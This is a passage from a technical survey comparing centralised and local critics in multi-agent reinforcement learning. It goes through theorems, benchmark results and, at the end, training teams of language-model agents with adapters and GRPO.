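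$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]\, \nabla \log \pi_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i\big]$$

Lyu and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the expected policy gradient is the same with a centralised or a decentralised critic. This also holds for a shared policy, whose gradient is the sum of the agents' gradients.

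The theorem assumes exact critics and experience from the current policies, so it doesn't cover methods with a replay buffer, such as MADDPG. In those methods, a local critic averages over actions from the teammates' earlier policies, so the argument for giving the critic everyone's actions still holds. The 2021 proof also cuts every history to a fixed length. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same group's 2023 journal extension, removes that restriction.

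### Knowing the best outcome doesn't help

The Climb Game, a standard test of coordination, shows what the theorem means in practice. Two agents each choose one of three actions, only once, and the table gives the team's reward for each pair of choices.

| | Agent 1 picks 1 | Agent 1 picks 2 | Agent 1 picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 picks 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 picks 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
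| **Agent 2 picks 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents pick action 1. If both start by choosing at random, action 1 is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 on average to agent 1, action 2 about −7.7 and action 3 about 3.7. A local critic learns these averages, so agent 1 moves towards action 3, and agent 2 does the same.

A centralised critic quickly learns that the joint action (1, 1) is worth 11. But when agent 1 picks action 1, agent 2 picks an action at random, so 11, −30 and 0 enter agent 1's gradient equally often. Their average is again −6.3. If agent 2 divided its other choices equally between actions 2 and 3, it would have to pick action 1 about 65% of the time before action 1 became agent 1's best choice.

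In 50 runs with each type of critic, Lyu and colleagues found that both teams settled on action 3, for a reward of 5. A joint controller always found the reward of 11. They describe the result as a local optimum, but it isn't strictly an equilibrium, because agent 2 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to action 2. Agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by doing the same. Neither agent could improve on 7 alone, so the team would be stuck there.

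### More noise in each update

The second theorem compares variances. Up to a constant factor, the variance of the gradient for each weight of agent *i*'s policy differs between the two critics by

$$\text{Var}_{\text{central}} - \text{Var}_{\text{local}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\,(\nabla \log \pi_i)^2\Big] \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is an average of squares and variances, so it can't be negative. A converged local critic has already averaged out the teammates' behaviour, while a centralised critic passes that variation on to the policy update. The 2021 proof also applies the inequality to the covariances between weights, which doesn't follow; the 2023 extension applies it only to the variances. The theorem covers one agent's gradient at a time, so it doesn't automatically extend to the summed gradient of a shared policy.

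Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the Morning Game. Agent 1 chooses cereal or pickles for breakfast, and agent 2 chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If both agents choose at random, a local critic assigns a value of 1.5 to cereal and 0.5 to pickles. A centralised critic assigns cereal a value of 3 or 0, depending on the drink.

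Agent 1 chooses cereal with probability θ. When θ = 0.5, the policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by +2 after cereal and by −2 after pickles. The table shows the gradient estimate from a single round.

| Agents' choices | Local critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal, milk | 3 | 6 |
| Cereal, vodka | 3 | 0 |
| Pickles, milk | −1 | 0 |
| Pickles, vodka | −1 | −2 |
| **Average** | 1 | 1 |
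| **Variance** | 4 | 9 |

Both averages equal the true gradient. Subtracting the expected reward of 1 from the critic's values, as the advantage does, cuts the variance to 0 with the local critic and to 5 with the centralised critic. Every round with the local critic then gives exactly the right update. COMA's baseline would reduce the variance with the centralised critic to 4.

Teammates' observations add noise in the same way as their actions do. Suppose an agent earns *r* for correctly guessing a coin toss that only its teammate can see, and −*r* for guessing wrong. A local critic's value is always 0, which is the best estimate available to the agent. A centralised critic receives the result of the toss as input, so its value is *r* or −*r*, with a variance of *r*².

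In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) showed that, with exact critics, this extra variance scales linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with how much each agent's exploratory actions affect the return. They also derived the baseline that minimises the variance, and an approximation of it significantly improved COMA and multi-agent PPO in StarCraft and simulated robot tasks. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its partially decentralised training scheme, P-DTDE, has lower variance than fully centralised training if both have unbiased critics.

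### A reward that needs all ten agents

The critics differ most in the game where a team earns 1 only if every agent picks 1. With ten agents that each pick 1 half the time, a converged local critic gives action 1 a value of 0.5⁹ = 1/512 and action 0 a value of 0. The expected reward is 1/1,024, so the advantages are +1/1,024 and −1/1,024. Multiplying them by +2 and −2 respectively gives a gradient estimate of 1/512 for both actions. This equals the true gradient, so the signal is tiny but has no noise.

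A centralised critic evaluated at the actions the agents took outputs 1 if all ten picked 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the reward, so again only one round in 1,024 is informative. COMA's baseline improves this only to one in 512, because an agent's advantage is zero unless all nine teammates picked 1.

However, the local critic first has to learn the value 1/512, which it can do only from successful rounds. After 100 rounds, there is a 91% chance that the team has never succeeded. In that case, the critic gives both actions a value of 0, and the policies don't change. Estimating the value to within about 10% takes roughly 100 successes, or 100,000 rounds. The value also changes as the team learns. If every teammate's probability of picking 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value increases fivefold.

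The centralised critic is easier to train here. If it stores its values in a table, one success is enough to learn that ten 1s earn a reward of 1, and that stays true however the policies change. The training program also knows every agent's policy, so it could average the critic's values over all 512 combinations of the teammates' actions and obtain 1/512 without another success. Methods that use only the sampled actions lose this advantage. With 200 agents, though, there would be far too many combinations to check, and a random sample would almost never include the winning one.

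### Critics that are still learning

In practice, critics never fully converge because the policies keep changing. Lyu and colleagues expect a centralised critic to handle this better. In the Morning Game, a local critic estimates the value of cereal from rewards that jump between 3 and 0, and the correct average moves whenever agent 2's policy changes. For a centralised critic, the reward for cereal with milk is always 3.

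Choosing between a local and a centralised critic involves a trade-off between bias and variance. A local critic's estimates are more likely to be out of date or wrong, which biases the policy updates. A centralised critic tends to have less bias but makes the updates noisier. Which problem matters more depends on the task.

Research on single agents supports the claim that extra information reduces bias. When different situations look the same to an agent, a critic limited to the agent's information can't tell them apart, a problem called aliasing. For critics that are linear functions of their inputs, *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) bounds the error after a finite amount of training and shows that giving the critic state information removes the terms in the bound caused by aliasing. In a simple model that can be solved exactly, *Learning Suffers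 More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) finds that aliasing shifts the point where learning settles, and that a critic with the full state removes the shift.

### What happened in the experiments

Lyu and colleagues compared the two critics on a wide range of tasks, mostly with two or three agents and usually with 20 runs per method. On most tasks, including three easy StarCraft maps, the critics performed about equally well. Where they clearly differed, the local critic usually did better.

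In one such task, Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. When they listen, the team loses 2 and each agent hears which side the tiger is on, with 85% accuracy. If both agents open the safe door, the team earns 20. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100. With a centralised critic, the agents learned to open an agreed door immediately, without listening, which earns −15 on average.

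Lyu and colleagues blame the noisier updates. When both policies keep shifting, the agents are unlikely to open the same door after listening. Half-learned coordination also earns low rewards. If each agent listens twice and then opens the door it thinks is safe, the team earns about −16.2 on average, which is worse than not listening. With three rounds of listening, the average rises to about 0. A team therefore has to get well past the first useful step before listening improves its reward.

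In Cleaner, two agents get a reward of 1 for every new cell they visit in a maze with two separate paths, so the best plan is to split up. Agents trained with a centralised critic both took the longer path and ignored the other. In three navigation tasks, some runs with a centralised critic had trouble reaching the best solution, while runs with a local critic reached it reliably.

Move Box tests coordination more directly. Two agents have to carry a box together, either to a nearby goal worth 10 or to a distant one worth 100. The team learned to go to the nearby goal with both types of critic. As in the Climb Game, the better option looks bad to each agent until its partner also favours it.

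In Capture Target, two agents must reach a moving target at the same time, but their observations of its position are unreliable. As the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12, the centralised critic fell behind. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to variance from the teammates' observations, and say that the larger grid increases nothing else. But it also increases the number of possible arrangements of the two agents and the target, from 4,096 to almost 3 million. The centralised critic may have done worse partly because it had more to learn.

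### Critics that receive only the state

The theorems above concern critics that receive the agents' histories. Many centralised critics instead receive the state, which is usually shorter and easier to learn from. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that a critic given only the state can bias the policy gradient, and that there is no general limit on the size of the bias. The proof extends a single-agent result from *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021).

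Agents act on what they have observed, and the same state can follow many different histories. A state-only critic averages over those histories, so it assigns the same value to a well-informed team and an ignorant one in the same state.

Dec-Tiger shows how large the error can be. Suppose both agents plan to listen twice and then open the door they think is safe. At the start, listening is worth −16.175. Once both have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening again and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9. (The extension gives 19.93, which leaves out the cost of the extra listening.) A state-only critic values listening at −18.175 in both cases. It has no record of what the agents have heard or how often they have listened, so its estimate includes the cost of listening three times instead of two. It therefore gives the agents no reason to gather information.

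The bias is small when agents have little need for memory. In the original StarCraft benchmark, for example, units out of sight rarely affect what an agent should do. State-only critics gave the best overall results in tests of COMA on several StarCraft maps. Results on such benchmarks may therefore hide the problem. The bias can even help by accident, as in Move Box, where the state-only critic was the one that led the team to the distant goal worth 100.

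Giving the critic both the joint history and the state removes the bias, because

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\,\big]$$

The proof has the same structure as before, and the drawback is again variance. If the critics are exact, a critic that uses history and state gives at least as much variance as one that uses only the joint history, which gives at least as much as a local critic.

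The extension nevertheless recommends a critic that uses both history and state as the first choice for an unfamiliar task. This critic is often easier to learn, which mattered more in the experiments than its extra variance. It did about as well as the alternatives on most tasks and usually better on harder ones, and in a predator-prey game it clearly beat critics with only the history or only the state. In 2021 the group had instead suggested starting with local critics because they scale better. The extension still recommends local critics when centralised training is difficult, for instance because there is no simulator.

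*Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design for teams of navigating agents. Its critic combines the global state with beliefs that the agents form from their histories.

### When the critic is only a baseline

The variance theorem applies to methods that multiply the gradient by the critic's own estimate of Q. IPPO and MAPPO instead use critics that estimate only V, and usually compute advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the critic's estimates with the rewards received over many steps. Those rewards vary with the teammates' behaviour whichever critic the team uses, but a better-informed critic may reduce the variance, because subtracting its value estimate can account for some of the teammates' influence.

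*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a centralised critic gives a better learning signal to agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates. In one example, two learning agents play with four teammates, and the team earns 1 whenever all six pick the same action. The four teammates mostly pick 0 in some games and mostly pick 1 in the rest. The learning agents both pick 0 in 80% of rounds and both pick 1 in the remaining 20%.

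If the critic also receives the four teammates' histories, it can tell which kind of game it is in. The variance of the advantage estimate for picking 0 then falls from 0.221 to 0.124. But if the learning agents pick 0 in only 20% of rounds, the same extra information raises the variance to about 0.265. With exact critics and the same estimate of Q, the better-informed baseline helps when

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\,\sigma_Q}$$

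where σ_V and σ_Q measure how much V and Q vary with the teammates' histories, and ρ is the correlation between them. V is an average over the agents' actions, so it follows Q most closely for the actions they pick most often. McAlinden and colleagues therefore expect the extra information to reduce variance overall, though they haven't proved it.

In their experiments, the better-informed critic matched or beat the other in every combination of game and algorithm. In a StarCraft battle, it significantly improved one of the two algorithms' results with all five types of unfamiliar teammate, but made no significant difference to the other's. These teammates had fixed policies, so the tests did not include the non-stationarity that arises when a whole team learns at once.

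A centralised critic can also reduce noise from future actions. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GAE remains noisy even with an exact critic for V, because the rewards depend on which actions the players happen to pick later. Their method trains a centralised critic for Q and averages its values over the possible actions at each later step, which replaces this noise with the critic's errors. In medium-sized games, an ideal opponent could gain over 15% less against the method's policies than against those from tuned versions of IPPO, MAPPO and two other algorithms. These games were all competitive, and good policies in such games have to stay random. A cooperative team can often settle on fixed actions, which would leave less noise to remove.

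## How do fully independent learners compare with centralised training?

Textbook accounts usually favour centralised training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states that independent learning works for simple cooperative tasks but struggles with complex ones, and that a centralised critic resolves non-stationarity during training. The first claim depends on experiments, many of which change two things at once. The second is too strong, because even MADDPG's critics have a moving target.

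MAPPO, as researchers usually run it, differs from fully independent learning in two ways. Its agents share policy parameters, so they learn from pooled experience, and its critic receives more information. If MAPPO performs better, either difference or both could be the reason. To isolate the effect of one, an experiment has to keep the other fixed.

### All four combinations in a warehouse

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) compares nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with both shared and separate networks. For PPO, this covers all four combinations of shared or separate networks with independent or centralised critics. The differences are clearest in the warehouse tasks, where robots see only nearby squares and, in this version, the whole team earns a reward when any robot delivers a requested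 shelf. The table shows the highest average return during training, over five runs.

| Warehouse | Separate policies, local critics | Separate policies, centralised critics | Shared policy, local critic | Shared policy, centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 8.7 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 14.1 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| Small, 4 robots | 5.8 | 13.8 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

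With four robots in the tiny warehouse, MAPPO with a shared policy beats fully independent PPO by 35.3. Adding only a centralised critic to independent PPO gains 24.6, and adding only parameter sharing gains 17.7. These separate gains sum to 42.3, more than the 35.3 from using both, so the two changes partly solve the same problem. With two robots and a shared policy, the centralised critic adds only 0.9, which is well within the margin of error.

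Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that a centralised critic helps four robots more because they get stuck in the narrow passages, which two robots rarely do. But that doesn't explain why the critic doubled the return of two robots with separate networks. The common reward may be another reason the critic helps. A robot earns the same reward when a teammate delivers a shelf on the far side of the warehouse, but its local critic can't predict that delivery, which makes the advantage estimates noisy. A shared policy trains on every robot's data, so it can average out some of this noise.

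In most of the benchmark's foraging tasks, agents see the whole grid, so a centralised critic can add little information. With four agents and five food items, local critics scored 0.67 and centralised critics 0.70 when the agents shared networks, compared with 0.69 and 0.45 when they had separate networks.

The choice of algorithm can also matter more than whether training is centralised. MADDPG, COMA, VDN and QMIX use centralised training, but none scored above 1.5 in any warehouse, with or without parameter sharing. Fully independent PPO scored at least 5.8. MADDPG, VDN and QMIX trained for a tenth as many steps as PPO because they reuse old data, but COMA trained for as long as PPO. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that rewards were too rare to train large networks on all agents' observations and actions.

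### The same critics on 23 StarCraft maps

The best-known evidence for "independent" learning comes from StarCraft. Both IPPO and MAPPO shared parameters in these experiments, so the results isolate the critic.

In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO won 80% of battles on the map corridor, while MAPPO won none. On 6h_vs_8z, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO 9%. The MAPPO figures came from another group's paper. But the team also tested a version of IPPO whose critic received the full state, and that version did substantially worse on several hard maps.

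Yu and colleagues later got very different results with MAPPO, which won 100% of battles on the corridor map, compared with 98.4% for IPPO. The earlier failure was therefore not due to an inherent weakness of centralised critics. The critic's input may have been part of the problem, since the game's own global state works less well on hard maps.

With their best critic input, MAPPO and IPPO were less than four percentage points apart on 22 of 23 maps. The table shows the median win rates on five of them. The two centralised critics received the same information, but one input contained duplicates.

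| Map | Agents | Local critic | Centralised critic, duplicates removed | Centralised critic, with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25m | 25 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| corridor | 6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 85.9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 63.3 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 85.9 |

On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the two centralised critics differ by 21 points, far more than the better one differs from the local critic. Results on that map vary widely from run to run, so the 21-point gap may be partly luck. On 27m_vs_30m, both centralised critics beat the local one, by 16 and 24 points, which is too much to dismiss as noise.

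PPO itself also explains part of IPPO's success. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the clipping that limits how far one update can move the policy and the critic. The resulting algorithm, which resembles older independent actor-critic methods, did poorly on all six maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't compensate. They suggest that clipping prevents the occasional disastrous update when teammates change their behaviour. If so, independent learning's poor reputation is partly due to the algorithms earlier researchers used with it.

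### Is it the number of agents or the hidden information?

The only large gap between the two versions in StarCraft is on the map with the most agents, so team size is an obvious possible cause. The map 25m has almost as many agents and no gap, but both versions win every battle there, which would hide any difference between them.

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test. It first shows that many of the original maps require agents to observe very little. Policies that received only the time step and the agent's index could learn only a fixed schedule of actions for each unit, yet on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane they did as well as policies with normal observations. A memorised plan works because each battle starts from almost the same position.

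The blind policies also won many battles on 27m_vs_30m, though fewer than normal policies did, so the gap on that map is unlikely to come from agents lacking information they need to act. However, the blind policies were trained with critics that received the full state. A centralised critic may help there because it estimates the value of a battle between 57 units more accurately, even if the marines don't need to see much of it.

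Ellis and colleagues found no policy that worked well without observations on corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m or 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Agents clearly need their observations on these maps, yet in Yu and colleagues' tests, local and centralised critics were within four points of each other on all four.

SMACv2 draws each team's units and starting positions at random, so a blind policy fails on every map. Ellis and colleagues trained teams of 5, 10 and 20 agents for ten million steps, with three runs per method. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically. Win rates were very low when 20 agents faced 23 enemies, which could hide a difference, but results were roughly even when the armies were the same size. A team of 20 therefore doesn't need a centralised critic merely because it is large.

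They also built a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it afterwards. MAPPO and QMIX came close to solving some of these battles when every agent could see the enemies in range, but did much worse when only the first agent could. Both methods use the full state in training. A critic can help an agent learn how to use its observations, but it can't provide the ones the agent is missing during a battle.

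In the card game Hanabi, Yu and colleagues varied the number of players more gradually. Only the centralised critic sees a player's own cards. The scores are out of 25 and averaged over at least three runs.

| Players | Own cards shown only to the centralised critic | Local critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 5 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
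| 5 | 4 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a centralised critic can be crucial as the number of players grows. The amount of hidden information can't explain this trend, because each player holds five cards in small games and only four in larger ones. With two players, including the hidden cards doubles the number of hand cards in the critic's input, from five to ten. With five players, it adds only a quarter, from 16 to 20, but the benefit is much larger.

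With five players, the missing cards could matter more because four others act before a player's next turn, and their choices depend partly on that player's hand. The larger game is also harder to learn. The gap was 0.62 in the best five-player runs (23.16 against 22.54), compared with 2.29 on average, so the centralised critic may mainly have prevented bad runs.

Neither explanation alone fits all the results. A centralised critic seems most useful when an agent's return depends heavily on its teammates and the agent's own observations predict that return poorly. A direct test would keep the 27 marines and change only how far they can see.

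### Navigation gives a less even result

Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025) found much larger differences in *CAMAR*, where they trained teams of 8 and 32 simulated robots to reach individual goals without colliding. They tested PPO and two algorithms that reuse old data: DDPG, the single-agent method behind MADDPG, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for staying random. All agents shared parameters, so only the critic changed. The table shows the percentage of agents at their goals when the episode ended.

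| Algorithm | Scattered obstacles, local critic | Scattered obstacles, centralised critic | Maze, local critic | Maze, centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 41 | 83 | 21 | 57 |
| SAC | 12 | 28 | 5 | 11 |
| DDPG | 34 | 4 | 17 | 3 |

Among scattered obstacles, a centralised critic doubled PPO's success rate but reduced DDPG's nearly to zero. Part of the gap between the two PPO versions may come from how fast they learn. MAPPO, which has the centralised critic, passed 60% success after about three million steps, while IPPO, which trains each agent independently, was still improving near the end of its 20 million.

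Pshenitsyn and colleagues blame MADDPG's failure on its critic's long input and on the difficulty of working out which agent deserves credit. They retrained it with a separate centralised critic for each of eight agents, and it still never succeeded, so sharing one critic wasn't the only problem. In their results, SAC had a higher success rate with a centralised critic on both types of map, although they write that it did worse. The centralised version did collide far more often, about once for every seven moves by an agent among scattered obstacles, while the local version had almost no collisions.

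Pshenitsyn and colleagues also ran a small test with separate policies, in which two robots of different sizes had to pass each other in a corridor. With local critics, separate policies did better than a shared policy, but they failed with a centralised critic. The researchers suggest that the critic handled large and varied inputs poorly. That explanation is weak for a team of two, and one small task is too little evidence to settle the question.

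Other recent studies do not settle how fully independent learners compare with centralised training. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 11 algorithms on a wide range of cooperative tasks, but none of the algorithms is an independent learner. Yamaguchi calls the learners in the crowded-grid experiments "fully independent", but they shared a network and a replay buffer, and the study had no centralised baseline.

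*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares independent learners with a joint controller that uses a single table of values for the team's joint actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a centralised critic or of parameter sharing. It does show that the rule for choosing between equally valued actions can determine which method performs better. If all values start at zero, a learner that always takes the first action on the list explores very differently from one that picks at random.

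As of late 2026, the evidence supports trying a centralised critic with PPO whenever the extra information is available. The centralised critic made little difference in most StarCraft battles but helped a lot in some warehouse and navigation tasks. The case for adding one to other algorithms is weaker. Fully independent learning, in which each agent has its own policy as well as a local critic, has been tested far less than the name "independent PPO" suggests.

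### Fewer samples, but a weaker goal

Independent learning has a strong theoretical argument in its favour. A learner that estimates a value for every joint action needs more data as the number of joint actions grows. V-learning, which Jin, Liu, Wang and Yu introduced in 2021, avoids this.

In V-learning, each agent keeps an estimate of each state's value to it and a rule for choosing its actions in that state. The rule works well even if an adversary sets the rewards. After every step, the agent updates both from its own action, its own reward and the next state, without needing to know what the other agents did. Because the rule allows for rewards that change unpredictably, the guarantee still holds while the other agents are learning.

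If S is the number of states, Aᵢ is the number of actions available to agent *i*, and ε is the permitted error, the number of games needed grows as

$$\frac{S \cdot \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{S \cdot \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times a power of the game's length. For eight pursuers with five moves each, the factor for actions is 5 instead of 390,625.

The guarantee assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the states are few enough to list in a table. Pursuers with a 7 by 7 window don't see the full state. The result is also an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which can be much worse than the best joint policy. In such an equilibrium, the agents follow a common plan that may include random choices, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to follow its own policy instead. V-learning's agents need a common source of random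 numbers to carry out the plan.

A small game shows how poor an equilibrium can be. Two agents each pick one of three actions. They earn 10 if one picks action 1 and the other picks action 3, and 2 if both pick action 2. They are penalised if both pick 1 or both pick 3, and any other combination earns 0. Always picking action 2 is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone earns 0 instead of 2. Tossing a shared coin to decide who picks 1 and who picks 3 is also an equilibrium, and it earns 10. Either equilibrium satisfies V-learning's guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the agents learn the better one.

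Papoudakis and colleagues repeated this game for 25 rounds in their benchmark, so the best possible return is 250. Without a penalty, IPPO and MAPPO both reached 250. With penalties from 25 to 100 and shared networks, both earned 50 in every run, or 2 per round. In the Climb Game, both earned 7 per round out of a possible 11. MAPPO's centralised critic didn't help in either game.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO could also fail in a hunting game that penalises agents for attacking large prey alone. They suspect that IPPO avoids this problem in StarCraft because a battle unfolds over many steps, which can turn one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

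V-learning needs so much less data because it only has to find an equilibrium, which may be worse than the team optimum. Suppose the eight pursuers play a single round in which exactly one of the 390,625 joint actions earns a reward. Any learner, centralised or independent, has to find that action by trial and error, which takes about 195,000 different attempts on average. Equilibria are much easier to find, because an unrewarded joint action is an equilibrium unless one pursuer could earn the reward by changing only its own action. That is true of only 32 unrewarded joint actions, so the other 390,592 are equilibria with zero reward.

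Related bounds have the same limitation. Song, Mei and Bai proved in 2021 that cooperative agents who improve their policies one at a time can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. The data they need grows with the sum of their action counts, which is 40 for the pursuers. Centralised training of separate policies doesn't necessarily give a stronger guarantee. Le and Ta prove that their capped sequential updates, which use the whole team's advantage, also approach a Nash equilibrium. The error shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of update rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

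### Who can train together?

The choice often depends on who has access to the data. A centralised critic needs every agent's observations, or the full state, throughout training. A shared policy also needs a common trainer to combine the agents' transitions or gradients and send back the new weights. IPPO with shared parameters therefore doesn't suit agents that can't pool transitions or gradients, even though its critic is local.

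A simulator usually removes these obstacles because one program creates all the observations and can pass them to any network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that researchers often train agents centrally, in a laboratory or a simulation, for safety and efficiency. Speed alone is a strong reason to use a simulation. Papoudakis and colleagues trained PPO for 40 million steps in the warehouse tasks. At the speed they measured, simulating that many steps with four robots takes about nine hours on one processor core, excluding the learning itself. Real robots making one move per second would need 463 days.

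Suppose instead that two companies run robots in the same warehouse. A centralised critic would need both companies' sensor data, which could reveal what each is shipping and for whom. With fully independent learning, each company can train on its own robots' observations, actions and rewards. If the robots are meant to maximise a common reward, somebody still has to measure it and send both companies the result, but that is only one number per step.

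Independent learners can also keep adapting after release, when the simulator's full state is no longer available. A robot can adjust to a slippery floor using its own experience. This is more realistic for small adjustments than for learning from scratch, given the 463 days. It is also risky, because exploratory moves can cause real damage and each company's updates change the environment for the other company's robots.

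*EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which models how carbon prices affect the power sector, gives a practical argument for local critics even when a simulator is available. IPPO is simpler to implement, it has fewer settings to tune, and no network has to get larger as agents are added.

The table sets out the four combinations.

| Approach | What training needs | Main gains | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
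| Separate policies, local critics (fully independent) | Each agent's own observations, actions and reward | Works across different owners; keeps data private; can continue after release | Little data per network; changing teammates; noisy credit for team rewards; poor equilibria |
| Shared policy, local critic (IPPO as usually run) | A common trainer; similar agents or an agent indicator | Up to N times as much data per network; critic input needn't grow with the team | Interference between unlike agents; noisy credit for team rewards; poor equilibria |
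| Separate policies, centralised critics (such as MADDPG) | A simulator or pooled data from all agents | Room for different roles; critics can account for teammates | Little data per policy; critic inputs that can grow with the team; poor equilibria |
| Shared policy, centralised critic (MAPPO as usually run) | A common trainer, plus a simulator or pooled data | Pooled experience and a better-informed critic; highest returns in the warehouse tests | Interference between unlike agents; sensitivity to the critic's input; poor equilibria |

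## What changes when each agent is a large language model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now build teams of these models, in which one model might write a program and another write tests for it. They can train these teams with reinforcement learning, and they again have to choose between shared and separate policies. But each policy can have billions of parameters, and many methods train no critic.

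### Role prompts and replies

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents in terms close to those used earlier. The language model is the policy, and its observation is the prompt, which contains the task, the conversation so far and instructions for the agent's role. A whole reply counts as one action, even if it runs to thousands of tokens, and may be a program, a criticism or a call to a tool such as a code interpreter. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) models such a team as a Dec-POMDP, with private observations and one team reward.

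If all agents share one language model, a role instruction such as "write tests for this program" serves as the agent indicator, in place of a one-hot index. A language model can follow that instruction before training starts, whereas an ordinary policy network has to learn what index 3 means. With Qwen3-1.7B, a model of 1.7 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that one untrained agent solved 7% of small Sudoku puzzles and an untrained team of two solved 69%. Part of that gain may come from the tools that the second role could use.

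Language-model agents also tend to act in turn and read what the others have written. Copies of one model can therefore avoid the problem in the XOR game, where identical agents must choose at the same time.

### One model, several models or several adapters

A team can use one set of weights for all roles, a separately trained model for each role, or one common model with a small adapter for each role. The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each weight matrix W of the common model frozen and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

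$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so the correction has 524,288 weights, about 3% as many. In a typical model of 8 billion parameters, rank-64 adapters on all such matrices have roughly 175 million weights in total.

The table compares the options for a team with three roles. Each trained parameter takes 16 bytes, as in the earlier memory calculation, and each frozen one takes 2.

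| Arrangement | Trained parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all roles | 8 billion | 128 GB |
| One model per role | 24 billion | 384 GB |
| Frozen model, one adapter for all roles | 175 million | 18.8 GB |
| Frozen model, one adapter per role | 525 million | 24.4 GB |

A fourth role would add 128 GB with separate models but only 2.8 GB with adapters. Generating text during training requires additional memory in every case.

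In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduce the graphics memory that separate models need by keeping only the active ones on the graphics cards. Their software also lets roles use models of different sizes, which a team sharing one model can't do. In a team that answers questions by searching for information, they replaced two of three 7-billion-parameter models with 3-billion-parameter ones. Performance stayed nearly the same, while the estimated running cost fell by 42%.

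### Why the critic often disappears

A critic for a language model is usually another large network. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), PPO's critic doubles memory use. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes a centralised critic as resource-intensive and unstable at this scale.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts. The model tries the same problem several times, and attempt *i* receives the advantage

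$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely.

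If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Rare rewards therefore remain a difficulty for GRPO, which also needs several attempts at every problem.

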